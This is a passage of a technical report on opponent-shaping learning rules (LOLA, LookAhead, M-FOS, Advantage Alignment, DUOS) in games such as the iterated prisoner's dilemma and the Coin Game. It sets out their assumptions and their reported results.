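Player 2 learns to defect if $s$ is zero and to cooperate if $s$ is above about 0.43. An ordinary learner in player 1's place has no reason to raise $s$, because against a fixed opponent without memory its payoff depends only on its average cooperation. The shaping term adds an incentive to raise $s$. Each unit of $s$ increases player 2's step by $3.5\eta$, and at $s = 0$ each unit of player 2's cooperation is worth 3.5 to player 1, so the term is $3.5\eta \times 3.5 = 12.25\eta$.

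Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for defecting alone and −3 for cooperating alone. Their players remembered one round and knew the exact gradients. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA players learned tit-for-tat 81.0 per cent of the time and earned −1.06 per round on average. Pairs of ordinary gradient learners did so 20.8 per cent of the time and earned −1.98. In matching pennies, LOLA players reached the equilibrium mix in 98.8 per cent of cases, and ordinary learners never did.

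The next table gives the average payoff of the player named in the row. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses LOLA.

| | Against an ordinary learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |

Against either of the first two opponents, a player does better with LOLA than with ordinary learning. The ordinary learner also gains when its opponent starts to shape it, but it earns less than the opponent. Second-order LOLA earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that LOLA earned against itself. So a player who correctly modelled its opponent as a LOLA player did worse, which fits the information paradox that Li and colleagues describe.

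### When both players shape

LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) stresses that this assumption is wrong when both players use LOLA. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found a game in which the mistake is costly to both. Two people ride a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. Each finds it easier to pedal forwards, but their efforts clash, so their payoffs are

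$$u_1 = 2x - (x+y)^2, \qquad u_2 = 2y - (x+y)^2.$$

Ordinary gradient learners settle where $x + y = 1$, and each earns 0 if they start with equal forces. A LOLA player expects the other to ease off if it pushes harder, so two LOLA players both push too hard. With both correction terms and a step of 0.1, they settle at $x + y = 1.33$ and each earns −0.44. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

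Dropping the shaping term and keeping anticipation removes the problem. Letcher and colleagues proved that this rule, LookAhead, converges to stable resting points from nearby starts in every game with smooth enough payoffs, if the steps are small and the resting point isn't degenerate. But LookAhead players mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so Letcher and colleagues bring back the shaping term, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. They reduce the factor when shaping would point the update against LookAhead's, and shrink it towards zero as play approaches a resting point. The resulting rule keeps LookAhead's convergence guarantee, and it learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA did.

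### Shaping without seeing inside the other player

The main objection to LOLA is that few real players could use it. It needs the other player's current parameters, payoff function and learning rule, which is more than any uncoupled rule may use. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from the other player's moves in the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. LOLA players picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60 per cent when they estimated them. Ordinary learners took coins without regard to colour. When a neural network represents the strategy, many different sets of parameters produce the same behaviour, so nobody can recover the true ones from moves alone.

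LOLA also looks only one step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts it with a second family of methods, which learn how to shape an opponent by trial and error over many episodes. The best known is M-FOS (2022). Newer methods in both families require a player to know less while it plays.

| Method | What the player uses about the other while learning |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters, payoffs and learning rule |
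| M-FOS | The other's current strategy in matrix games, or its rewards in the Coin Game |
| Advantage Alignment | Estimates of how good each outcome is for the other |
| DUOS | The other's moves |

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the derivative through the other player's step with a simple form of reciprocity. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the player's average. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula in which each action's score is its own advantage plus an extra term. That term is the product of a small weight, the discounted sum of the player's past advantages and the action's advantage for the other player. For example, if the weight is 0.1 and the action's advantage for the other player is 3, the score rises by 0.6 when the player's discounted past advantages add up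 to 2 and falls by 0.6 when they add up to −2. The method also works with more than two players.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, published in 2026, presents a method for influencing the other player's beliefs instead of its parameters. The method improved play in small games with mixed motives, but in richer games with hidden roles the results depended heavily on how well the player estimated values.

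*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the remaining requirements. Its method, DUOS, uses a small neural network as the learning rule. After each match, the network receives the player's own payoff matrix and, for each outcome of the previous round, how often it occurred, how the other player then moved, and what the player earned. It outputs a change in the player's probability of cooperating after each outcome. The player never sees the other's strategy, payoffs or learning rule, so DUOS is an uncoupled rule in this report's terms. In a tournament of five games against established shaping methods, including some that see the other player's parameters or strategy, DUOS came first on average. It also came first when each method played itself.

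DUOS needs much more information during training. Lee and colleagues trained the network on simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, 40 per cent of them against a copy of itself, 40 per cent against ordinary gradient learners, and the rest against players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. They then added opponents trained to exploit it. The simulation computed exact payoffs for both players, and when DUOS played a copy of itself, each received the average of their two payoffs. This directly rewards cooperation between copies, so DUOS's success against itself doesn't show that selfish learners would discover cooperation without that reward.
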